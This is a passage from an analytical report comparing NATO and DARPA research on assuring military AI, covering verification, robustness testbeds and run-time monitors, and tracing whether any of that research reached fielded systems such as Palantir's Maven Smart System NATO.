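The engineers want to prove that the command stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for every brightness from 0.4 to 0.6. The simplest method passes the ends of the range through the network:

1. For h₁, the limits are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.
2. For h₂, they are 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.
3. The lowest possible y is the smallest h₁ minus the largest h₂: 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3.
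4. The highest possible y is the largest h₁ minus the smallest h₂: 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

The command therefore stays within the required limits. The proof covers infinitely many brightness values, which no number of test images could do.

The calculated range is three times as wide as the true one. In this range of brightness, y equals x − 0.5, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The method treats the two neurons as if they were unrelated, so it combined two values that cannot occur together: h₁ = 0.8, which requires a brightness of 0.4, and h₂ = 1.1, which requires a brightness of 0.6.

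The error grows with every layer. Say that the engineers insert two more neurons before the output:

g₁ = max(0, 2h₁ − h₂)

g₂ = max(0, h₁)

y = g₁ − g₂

The output is still x − 0.5 for every brightness in the range. But the calculated limits are now 0.5 and 1.5 for g₁ and 0.8 and 1.2 for g₂, which gives −0.7 and 0.7 for y. A third layer of the same kind would widen them to −1.5 and 1.7. The proof fails even though the network behaves exactly as before, so a failed proof does not mean a network is unsafe.

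Engineers can get narrower limits by splitting the input range. For the network with two layers, brightness from 0.4 to 0.5 gives limits of −0.4 and 0.3, and brightness from 0.5 to 0.6 gives −0.3 and 0.4. Both are within the required limits, so the proof works again. Splitting one input takes little computing, but splitting each of 100 inputs in two gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁰. Other methods get narrower limits by tracking how the neurons depend on each other, but they take more computing.

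A more basic difficulty is that someone has to describe the inputs mathematically. This is easy for a range of brightness values, such as 0.4 to 0.6, but nobody has a formula that covers every photograph of a wet taxiway.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) leaves the neural network out of the proof. The system it studies steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway, using a 24-layer network, TaxiNet, to estimate the aircraft's position from a camera image. The method derives the conditions these estimates must meet for the whole system to satisfy two safety requirements, which an industrial partner supplied. The proof holds as long as the estimates meet those conditions, so testers still have to measure how often they do. The proof also uses a simplified model in which the aircraft's position changes in steps.

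### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

The Assured Autonomy programme aimed for what DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls continual assurance. Developers make a provisional case for a system's safety during design, and the system keeps checking that case while it operates. This could help with software that changes faster than testers can repeat their trials. The most fully described demonstration used an experimental Boeing system that taxied an aircraft with the help of a neural network.

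*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers first looked for failures in simulation. They used a toolkit called VerifAI to search automatically for conditions that made the aircraft stray far from the centre line or leave the runway. They then sorted the failures into types, confirmed their causes with further tests and retrained the network. This eliminated several types of failure and improved the system overall, but this kind of search cannot prove that no failures are left.

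The teams then tried their safety methods on a small aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its picture, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

This is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor watches a complicated controller and takes over when necessary. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, because engineers cannot yet prove enough about neural networks. The monitor can be a conventional program that people can check. Automatic systems that stop aircraft from hitting the ground already work this way, but they watch a human pilot and contain no machine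 learning.

A monitor needs a safe action to fall back on. An aircraft can usually stop on a taxiway but not in flight, and a vehicle that stops under fire may be in more danger than before.

DARPA's account gives the length of the first phase, 18 months, but not the number of test runs, missed obstacles or unnecessary stops, which would show whether the monitor is practical. For example, a monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000 at random would stop the aircraft about once every 100 seconds.

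Some of the researchers also worked on *assurance cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is fit for its purpose, with evidence for each claim. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) applies the idea to an uncrewed aircraft that taxies by itself. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) adds measures of confidence that the system recalculates as it runs. For example, the software might calculate 99 per cent confidence that the aircraft will stay within two metres of the centre line, then slow the aircraft down if rain reduces that to 80 per cent. An overestimate would be dangerous because the aircraft might not slow down when it should.

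Other teams tested an army vehicle that used laser measurements to tell obstacles from the ground, and an uncrewed undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. DARPA says machine learning significantly reduced the undersea vehicle's time and energy use but gives no figures. CMRE published a detection rate from its trial off Portugal, which is less flattering than DARPA's claim but more informative for a possible buyer.

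The evaluation teams came from Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the US Army, which provided the test vehicles. They could judge whether a method worked on real equipment, but they also had an interest in a successful demonstration. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said the technology still needed important work before deployment.

### GARD's shared testbed

DARPA began Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because most defences worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack. As an example of an attack, DARPA (2019) described an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit.

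It also had to make the results comparable. Suppose one developer reports 70 per cent accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by 4/255, and another reports 60 per cent for changes of 8/255. These figures don't show which defence is better. GARD's teams built Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run different defences through the same scenarios and repeat the tests.

DARPA's *GARD* lists three other public resources. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains ready-made attacks and defences. APRICOT is a dataset for studying attacks that use physical patches, like the printed patterns on RAND's Jeep, against object detectors. Google Research contributed "test dummies", each based on a common idea for a defence, for developers to practise evaluating.

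DARPA's summary shows that GARD improved the means of testing, but it does not give any defence's accuracy under attack, so it does not show that the programme achieved the general defences DARPA wanted. In January 2022, almost three years after GARD's launch, programme manager Bruce Draper still described methods of defending trained models as "brand new" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

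If every team develops its defence on a shared testbed, the defences may fit its scenarios too closely, as radar researchers' methods may have done with MSTAR. Evaluators therefore need some attacks that the teams have not seen.

Public tools also need maintenance after a programme's funding ends. The software index Ecosyste.ms shows 45 releases of the original Armory but no changes for more than two years. Armory's developers now reserve that version for GARD's own researchers and direct everyone else to a successor, armory-library.

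### AIQ and SABER

DARPA has since started two programmes that continue this work. One of them, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), is meant to find out whether mathematics can guarantee what an AI system can do, rather than only describe its past test results. If it succeeds, testers might be able to predict a classifier's accuracy in snow from its results in other conditions. AIQ's programme manager, Patrick Shafto, led an XAI team at Rutgers University.

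SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) deals with *operational red teaming*, in which an authorised team plays the opponent and looks for weaknesses in a complete military system under realistic conditions, so that the system's owner can correct them. Unlike someone who edits image files, a red team has to contend with the sensor, the weather and the operators, so its results could help settle whether attacks on target recognition matter in the field.

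Measured results from either programme are hard to find in public, and SABER may never publish its most important ones.

### NATO and DARPA compared

Funding is difficult to compare because NATO's accounts leave out the salaries that members pay, and DARPA's programme pages do not give total costs. SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* puts the institute's share of one project at 2.02 million, presumably in dollars.

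| | NATO's STO | DARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Members pay their own researchers; CMRE earns income from customers | DARPA pays the teams; SRI received 2.02 million for its part of one project |
| Duration | Usually up to three years for a research task group | Four years for XAI, in phases of 18 and 30 months |
| Who evaluates | Usually the group or laboratory that did the work | A naval laboratory for XAI; companies and an army centre for Assured Autonomy |
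| Shared data | Often only within a group | Some public datasets, such as APRICOT |
| Released code | Hard to find | XAI toolkit, Armory, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Assured Autonomy tools |
| User studies | ANTICIPE, without public measurements | Controlled experiments, some with published statistics |
| Military participation | Staff and operators take part in exercises | Military laboratories evaluate and host tests; the StarCraft study used gamers |
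| Publication | Many restricted reports, some journal papers | Many papers by the teams; short public summaries |

DARPA builds systems and measures them, and so does NATO's CMRE, which designed its own sonar networks, tested them on five coasts and published scores for each. The STO's panels mostly pool and review existing knowledge, and their surveys and meetings produced most of the public conclusions about robustness, though they have also built and tried prototypes, including ANTICIPE. The table seems to support a common view that NATO as a whole works mostly as the panels do, but this is not true of CMRE.

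DARPA also pools knowledge. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), by XAI's psychology team, reviewed earlier research and found that most user studies had fewer than 100 participants, many of them students or people recruited online. The review improved the programme's later experiments by helping it choose its measures.

The more important difference is that a DARPA programme manager can require comparisons, while the leader of a NATO group has to persuade laboratories funded by other governments to make them. The DARPA manager can make funded teams test a system with and without explanations, or run their defences on the same software. A NATO group can discover that a problem exists in several countries, but it will struggle to show which country's solution is best.

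DARPA's experiments can show that an explanation helps gamers with a planted fault, but not that it helps a tired intelligence officer with an unexpected one. The XAI team at the Palo Alto Research Center planned to have drone operators and analysts evaluate its system, which would have been closer to military use. A programme run by one country also does not normally show whether allies' systems will work together, and its success depends on the manager having chosen the right problem. NATO's exercises can reveal problems with security rules, communications and multinational staffs that laboratory researchers would not think to simulate.

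DARPA's programmes can also stop at a demonstration, as NATO's often do. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes XAI's final product as a software toolkit that others could develop further. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) featured Assured Autonomy on its website in *Assured Autonomy* (2022), which shows interest in the programme but not that the armed forces used its results.

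### What passed between them

The clearest link is MSTAR, the collection of radar data that DARPA sponsored with the US Air Force. The French experiments with simulated images and the experiment that masked vehicles and shadows both relied on it, although neither was a NATO study.

Ideas also travelled in the other direction, but mostly outside NATO's structure. Gunning and Aha cite a 2017 survey of explanation methods by Chakraborty, Tomsett and colleagues, which came out of a workshop of the UK-US alliance DAIS. David Williams took sonar expertise from CMRE to Penn State University in the United States, but not to DARPA. The responsible AI toolkit that NATO adapted came from a part of the Pentagon other than DARPA.

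DARPA's free software could be more useful to NATO than these links suggest. The *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* offers the Assured Autonomy programme's tools to anyone, and Armory's successor is also public. Several allies could run the same attacks on their own classifiers and share the scores. The scores would not be fully comparable, because one country's images might be easier to classify than another's, but each country would know which attacks the others had tried.

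## The record of what reached NATO's forces

Free software and published methods help allied forces only if somebody builds them into equipment or uses them to test it. The clearest case of AI in daily use at NATO's headquarters is Maven Smart System NATO, which the alliance bought from the US company Palantir in 2025. Its publicly known origins are in a US military programme. ANTICIPE, the decision-support tool that an STO group tested in 2023, was still a prototype in the STO's 2024 review.

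### What counts as reaching the forces

Showing that STO research reached a fielded system requires two pieces of evidence. The first is a named product that NATO commands or member forces use in their normal work, not just in exercise trials. The second is a document that traces a method, dataset, requirement or test behind that product to a particular STO study.

A resemblance between a product and a study is not enough to show that the product's developers used the study. A company might train its vehicle classifier on simulated images with random ground brightness, as the French radar researchers did, but its developers could have learned that technique from one of many university papers.

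Forces can adopt a tool, a standard, a test method, or knowledge that people bring with them. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What the forces adopt | Example | Document that would establish the link |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | A navy's mine hunters run a network that CMRE designed | A delivery record or licence that names the network |
| A standard | NATO requires camera tests to use an algorithm in place of a human observer | A reference in the standard to SET-330 |
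| A test method | A test centre checks sonar software on a coast missing from the training data | A test plan that cites CMRE's study |
| Knowledge carried by people | A scientist from SET-283 writes her army's requirements for a radar classifier | Requirements that cite the group's findings |

Knowledge carried by people is probably the most common of the four and the hardest to document. A scientist who spends three years in a task group can advise her defence ministry for decades, but few of her memos will mention the group.

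A search that finds no public document is therefore weak evidence that a study had no effect. Suppose that half of all studies influence a fielded system, and that only one in five of those influences leaves a public trace. If a thorough search finds nothing, the probability that the study had an influence is still:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44, or 44 per cent

The search has lowered the estimate by only six percentage points.

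### ANTICIPE after the exercise

NATO Allied Command Transformation sponsored the 2023 experiment with ANTICIPE partly to inform its work on new concepts, so the experiment could be useful even if NATO never bought the tool. According to NATO STO, no Article 5 exercise before this one had included a test of an AI tool that helps people make decisions. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO's largest exercises, calls Maven the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. Both descriptions can be true, because a shadow headquarters tried ANTICIPE for two weeks, whereas NATO bought Maven for permanent use.

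ANTICIPE itself does not meet the standard because the STO's accounts describe a trial rather than normal use. It could still have influenced what NATO asked for when it bought Maven. According to the NATO Communications and Information Agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement to the final contract on 25 March 2025. NATO must therefore have outlined the requirement around September 2024, the year after the trial.

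The two products also do some of the same work. Maven's software picks out people, places and equipment in raw intelligence reports and suggests how they are connected, according to conference slides by the chief data officer at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium (Gustave, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*). ANTICIPE searched similar reports for cues that the staff had defined in advance.

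IST-192's technical report was still forthcoming when the STO wrote its review of 2024, so the people who wrote the requirement could not have read the published version. They could have heard about the trial from officers who took part or saw a briefing. NATO's announcements describe the requirement only in general terms. Establishing a link between the trial and the requirement would take the requirement's full text or an account by the people who wrote it.

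### Sonar and radar recognition

CMRE is more directly connected to NATO's commands than the panels are, because the commands ask it for work. Its director reported a growing number of requests in 2024 from SHAPE, NATO's Maritime Command and Allied Command Transformation (ACT). ACT probably paid for CMRE's 2023 work on autonomous mine countermeasures, because NATO STO lists that work under project codes that begin with "SAC". The centre's quantum projects, which the Office of the Chief Scientist and ACT fund, have one code that begins with "OCS" and one that begins with "SAC".

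ACT's payment for the work does not show that a system was fielded, because ACT develops concepts and tries out new technology, while the ships and vehicles that hunt mines belong to national navies. MUSCLE, which carried CMRE's sonar networks on five coasts and off Portugal, is a research vehicle. Evidence that CMRE's recognition software had reached the forces would most likely be in a navy's contract, acceptance test or user manual.

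The French defence procurement agency offers one promising route for this research to reach NATO's forces. It helped CMRE develop the method that applies eight networks to a whole sonar scene, and it buys equipment for the French navy. It therefore knows the method well and can ask suppliers to include it in that equipment. Joint development alone does not show that any French mine hunter runs the software.

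A navy could also adopt a test method from CMRE without using any of its networks. The residual risk map, for example, could work with another manufacturer's detector, provided the navy replaced CMRE's reference data with tests of that detector.

For radar recognition, the nearest alliance system is a satellite programme. By December 2025, NATO's headquarters could draw on satellite data from member countries and companies, according to NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability*. The programme meets the first condition because it is a named system in use, but satellite images can reach analysts without any recognition software. An analyst may find the vehicles by eye, a national agency may run its own classifier before sharing the result, or a company may sell images with the objects already labelled.

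To connect the programme to SET-283, someone would have to identify the software that labels the images and find out where its methods came from. Commercial software is one possible source. Gustave's diagram of Maven includes Safran AI, a French company that sells programs for finding objects in satellite images, but the only models marked as deployed are two language models.

### Standards that draw on STO work

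NATO members record common procedures and technical formats in standardisation agreements (STANAGs). A study can influence many products at once if its results enter one of these agreements.

The STO says that the group SAS-158, which designed a way to plan the use of many connected sensors, provided input for standardising such planning. Another group, IST-176, studied existing agreements and civilian standards for connecting everyday devices to military command systems. In its experiments, different systems successfully exchanged messages through MQTT, a common civilian protocol. These descriptions cover only what the groups offered. Establishing what NATO used would require a standard that cites their reports, or a record of the committee that wrote it.

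The Modelling and Simulation Group has the most developed route to NATO's forces, with its own subgroup for standards. STO groups worked for years on the C2SIM standard with the civilian body that publishes it. C2SIM sets a common format for the orders and reports that command systems and simulators exchange, so it could help allies run the same simulated battle with their different systems. It sets no requirement for how accurate a machine learning program in that battle must be.

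A robustness standard is harder to agree on than a message format. Engineers can check in an afternoon whether two systems exchange messages correctly. For a vehicle classifier, countries would have to agree on the terrain, the weather, the number of trials and the acceptable error rate. The review board's certification standard, due by the end of 2023, was supposed to cover how projects manage such questions.

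### Maven Smart System NATO

According to Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*, Palantir's Maven platform originally automated object recognition in surveillance footage. NATO's much broader version connects the command systems of different headquarters and gives staff a shared picture, mostly on maps, for planning operations and selecting targets.

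The software works in roughly four steps:

1. It collects data from member countries, NATO's own systems and open sources.
2. It converts the data to a shared structure, or ontology, in which, for example, a jet is a type of air platform that carries certain weapons.
3. AI models and other programs use the structured data. They might extract the names of enemy units from reports, match duplicate records or flag a lorry that appears to be travelling at 500 miles an hour.
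4. Staff see the results in applications for particular tasks, such as planning or targeting.

Gustave describes one application that deals with readiness. Each of the 32 members reports its forces' condition in its own way, and it takes staff too long to tell a commander which forces could carry out a plan. AI models clean up the reports, and staff can then question a language model about them. This is useful, but mistakes can be hard to notice. For example, if the software wrongly treats the records of two tank battalions as duplicates, the plan will leave out one of them.

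Predicted data need similar care. Gustave lists filling in missing values from historical patterns as one way AI can help analysts clean data. A program might estimate a convoy's fuel use from its speed and the terrain. On a dashboard, that estimate looks the same as a measurement unless the software labels it as an estimate.

The users are mainly in Allied Command Operations (ACO), which plans and runs NATO's operations and has its headquarters at SHAPE. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports more than 10,000 users in 2026. Task Force Maven, an eight-person team at SHAPE, led the introduction and was due to double in size.

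NATO did not disclose the price of Maven. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that US commands around the world already used the system heavily. The purchase took only six months, largely because Maven already had years of development and military use behind it.

The roll-out took longer. NATO expected ACO to begin using Maven within 30 days of the announcement on 14 April 2025, and that August the Joint Warfare Centre described it as deployed across ACO. But in March 2026, Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO deputy commander, told the defence publisher Janes that Maven was "already installed" at SHAPE and at the joint headquarters in Brunssum. He said NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding" what the system could do. The two accounts probably differ in what they count as deployment, since a headquarters can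 have access to software long before most of its staff rely on it.

Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026) leaves out "technical", but the word matters because the software was ready before all its intended users had it. NATO's announcement presents the milestone as opening the way to further installation at all of ACO's subordinate headquarters.

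Maven clearly meets the first condition for a fielded system. For the second, public accounts credit Palantir, SHAPE and NCIA, not an STO study. STO research may still have shaped the requirement or how staff use the product, particularly through officers who worked on both the research and Maven.

### What is public about Maven's testing

NATO says it tested Maven extensively in the year before June 2026, including in several exercises, but the accounts give few details and no error rates. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, commander of the Joint Warfare Centre, says that in Steadfast Deterrence 2026 Maven automated the writing of the exercise script and the responses of the simulated enemy.

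That tests how well Maven helps people run an exercise, which is a different task from understanding a real enemy. It could even make other tests too easy. If a language model writes the intelligence reports for an exercise and a similar model extracts the enemy's units from them, the second model will process clear sentences in a familiar style. Reports from tired soldiers and intercepted radio calls would be a harder test.

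Allies also missed an opportunity to test Maven's connections with other systems in 2025. A NATO official told Janes that, for technical reasons, Maven would not officially be tested alongside other systems at CWIX, the annual exercise where countries check whether their command systems work together. The official hoped for deeper involvement in the 2026 exercises. Maven's main purpose is to connect different systems, so results from such a test would be more informative than the number of users.

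In 2026, NCIA confirmed in a letter to SHAPE that Maven met all of ACO's requirements, and NATO's Security Accreditation Board allowed the system to operate on the alliance's classified network. The letter records a *verification*, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the requirements whether they included, for example, a limit on the share of enemy units the software misses. NCIA also bought and delivered the system, so its confirmation is not an independent audit. The accreditation, like ANTICIPE's, covers only security.

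NATO's six principles also cover products it buys from companies, but a published assessment of Maven against them is hard to find. Gustave's slides include the six principles and the review board in an overview of NATO's policy, but do not mention a board review of Maven. NATO may have done a self-assessment without publishing it.

Officials have described features that are relevant to three of the principles. In Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer directing Task Force Maven, says the team is building an audit trail that records where each piece of data came from, who or what changed it, and when. This supports *traceability*, and an analyst could use it to find that three seemingly separate reports repeat one source. It does not show why a language model drew a particular conclusion from those reports.

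A second feature could help to keep use of the system *lawful*. When a country supplies an image on the condition that nobody uses it for targeting, NATO can attach a tag that keeps the image out of the software's targeting functions. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that users then "can't even make the mistake". Testers could check this by adding 299 tagged images and counting how many appear in a list of possible targets. They should also check whether text derived from the images keeps the tag. If a model summarises a tagged image as "six launchers at the crossroads" and the summary is untagged, the information could still reach the targeting staff.

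*Governability* requires NATO to be able to switch Maven off, but some allies worry more that someone else could do so. In October 2026 a Palantir executive, Louis Mosley, said that neither the company nor the US government could switch it off remotely. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026) notes that this is the company's assurance, not an independent technical finding. David says that the software runs on NATO's own servers and that NATO controls all updates. An independent team could disconnect the servers from outside networks for a month and check whether everything still worked. This would not show how long Maven would stay secure without updates from Palantir.

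Updates are also the main difficulty in testing for *reliability*. Maven can use any AI model, and by 2026 NATO had deployed one from the French company Mistral and one from Meta. David expected full accreditation to let his team add new connections quickly without repeating the whole security procedure. But someone would need to repeat the accuracy tests whenever the team replaced one language model with another, because the new model might miss or invent different units even though the screens looked the same.

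### Allies' choices in late 2026

Members disagree on whether to depend on Maven for their own forces. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for it in November. That month, Reuters' *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* described plans for other systems in France, Germany and the Netherlands. France wants an operational version of its own platform, Arcadia, by mid-2027. A person familiar with Germany's shortlist said it did not include Palantir, and expected the chosen system to provide, within a year, about 80 per cent of what the army needs.

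The Dutch position apparently changed or was more complicated than it first seemed. In July, Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish article drawing on *The Times*, listed the Netherlands among the countries that had chosen Palantir. By November the Dutch government wanted a European alternative within two years, although its forces still used some Palantir software.

If these plans succeed, NATO will have several AI platforms that have to exchange data, each with its own structure and models. A German program might pass "probable launcher, 60 per cent" to Maven, which would then have to either show a launcher on the map or leave it off. IST-169 planned to study this problem of combined allied models, which now concerns real products.

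### The obstacles between research and use

Most allied equipment belongs to individual member nations, so NATO cannot order a navy to install CMRE's software. The navy's contract may also allow only the manufacturer to change its sonar software. A useful result may therefore have to wait until the navy next buys sonar, perhaps ten years later.

Task groups also end with a report and have no budget to turn a prototype into a product. Someone else would have to rewrite the research code, obtain security accreditation, train users and retrain the model when conditions change. Defence researchers call the gap between prototype and product the "valley of death". John-Mikal Størdal, director of the STO's Collaboration Support Office, acknowledged the problem in the review of 2024 when he praised work on a plan for using directed-energy weapons because it introduced a solution.

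Because of secrecy, a researcher may develop a classifier on public images, and an army may then test it on secret ones. If it fails, the army may be unable to tell the researcher how, so the next version can have the same fault. David says sharing data among 32 countries is difficult partly because the members have different security classification rules.

David considers culture and bureaucracy the biggest obstacle. He says that NATO and Europe tend to "over-engineer policies" and regulate technology too heavily. His team therefore tests systems together in live exercises before members have signed a standardisation agreement, hoping that a convincing demonstration will persuade them to agree on one. SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) also names outdated culture and complex bureaucracy as obstacles. In an article for Wavell Room (2025),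 members of the task force describe themselves as part of a "digital insurgency" for faster adoption.

These officers know the obstacles from experience, but they also have a programme to promote. Paperwork that protects nobody slows projects down, but so does the testing that the STO's groups spent years recommending. A live exercise can quickly show that two systems do not exchange data, but it is a poor way to measure rare errors.

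Commercial products also arrive faster than research results. Maven took about 21 months to go from an outline of the requirement to full technical capability. A research task group that started the same day and used its full three years would finish more than a year later than Maven. ANTICIPE took three years just to get from its planned exercise to its actual one. The comparison favors Maven because the 21 months exclude its years of development in the United States, but a commander who needs a system next year will still choose one that is already available.

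The STO can reply that the panels' job was always to support member nations, not to equip NATO's headquarters. Størdal describes their programme as giving nations the science and technology they need to develop their own capabilities. On this view, the customers are the national laboratories, which pay the researchers and use the results at home. SET-283 could then succeed without any NATO command hearing of it, for example if a Norwegian laboratory used its comparisons to choose a method for a Norwegian radar.

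This is a fair answer for a network that has no money to build products, but it makes success very hard to check, because the evidence would be in the files of some thirty defence ministries. Two years after a group ends, the STO could ask each laboratory which of the group's results it had used, and publish a short summary without naming any equipment. The answer fits CMRE less well, since its director describes the centre's mission as supporting NATO's operational forces and helping them become more effective, faster.

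### DIANA, the rapid adoption plan and Task Force X

NATO's newer programmes mainly bring companies' products to the forces. They could bring assurance research too if the people who run them used the STO's methods to decide which products work.

DIANA gives young companies grants and access to its test centres. If a start-up offered a program that recognises vehicles from a drone, a test centre could try it on images from a place the company had never seen, report the results for each type of terrain and repeat the test under attack. These practices all appear in the research on radar, sonar and adversarial examples. If the centre's test plan cited an STO study, and an army bought the program after the test, the case would meet the standard as the adoption of a test method. Some laboratories probably work both for DIANA and in STO groups, which would make this kind of transfer easier.

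The 2025 rapid adoption plan allows at most 24 months to bring a product into service, which is less time than a research task group usually runs. A group that starts when an army chooses a product will therefore finish too late to help. The STO would have to develop its tests in advance for a class of products, such as vehicle classifiers for drones, and test centres would have to keep suitable images ready.

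Task Force X, led by ACT, brings uncrewed vessels into allied naval operations and began in the Baltic in 2025. NATO intends to apply its principles to autonomous systems that use AI, partly through the review board, so the principles should cover these vessels. Months at sea can include conditions that short trials lack, such as fog, ice, heavy traffic and crews who no longer pay special attention to the new equipment. To use this experience for assurance, the navies would have to record the recognition software's errors as well as its successes. An operator who sees the software label a buoy as a small boat might ignore the error, and the developers would not learn of it.
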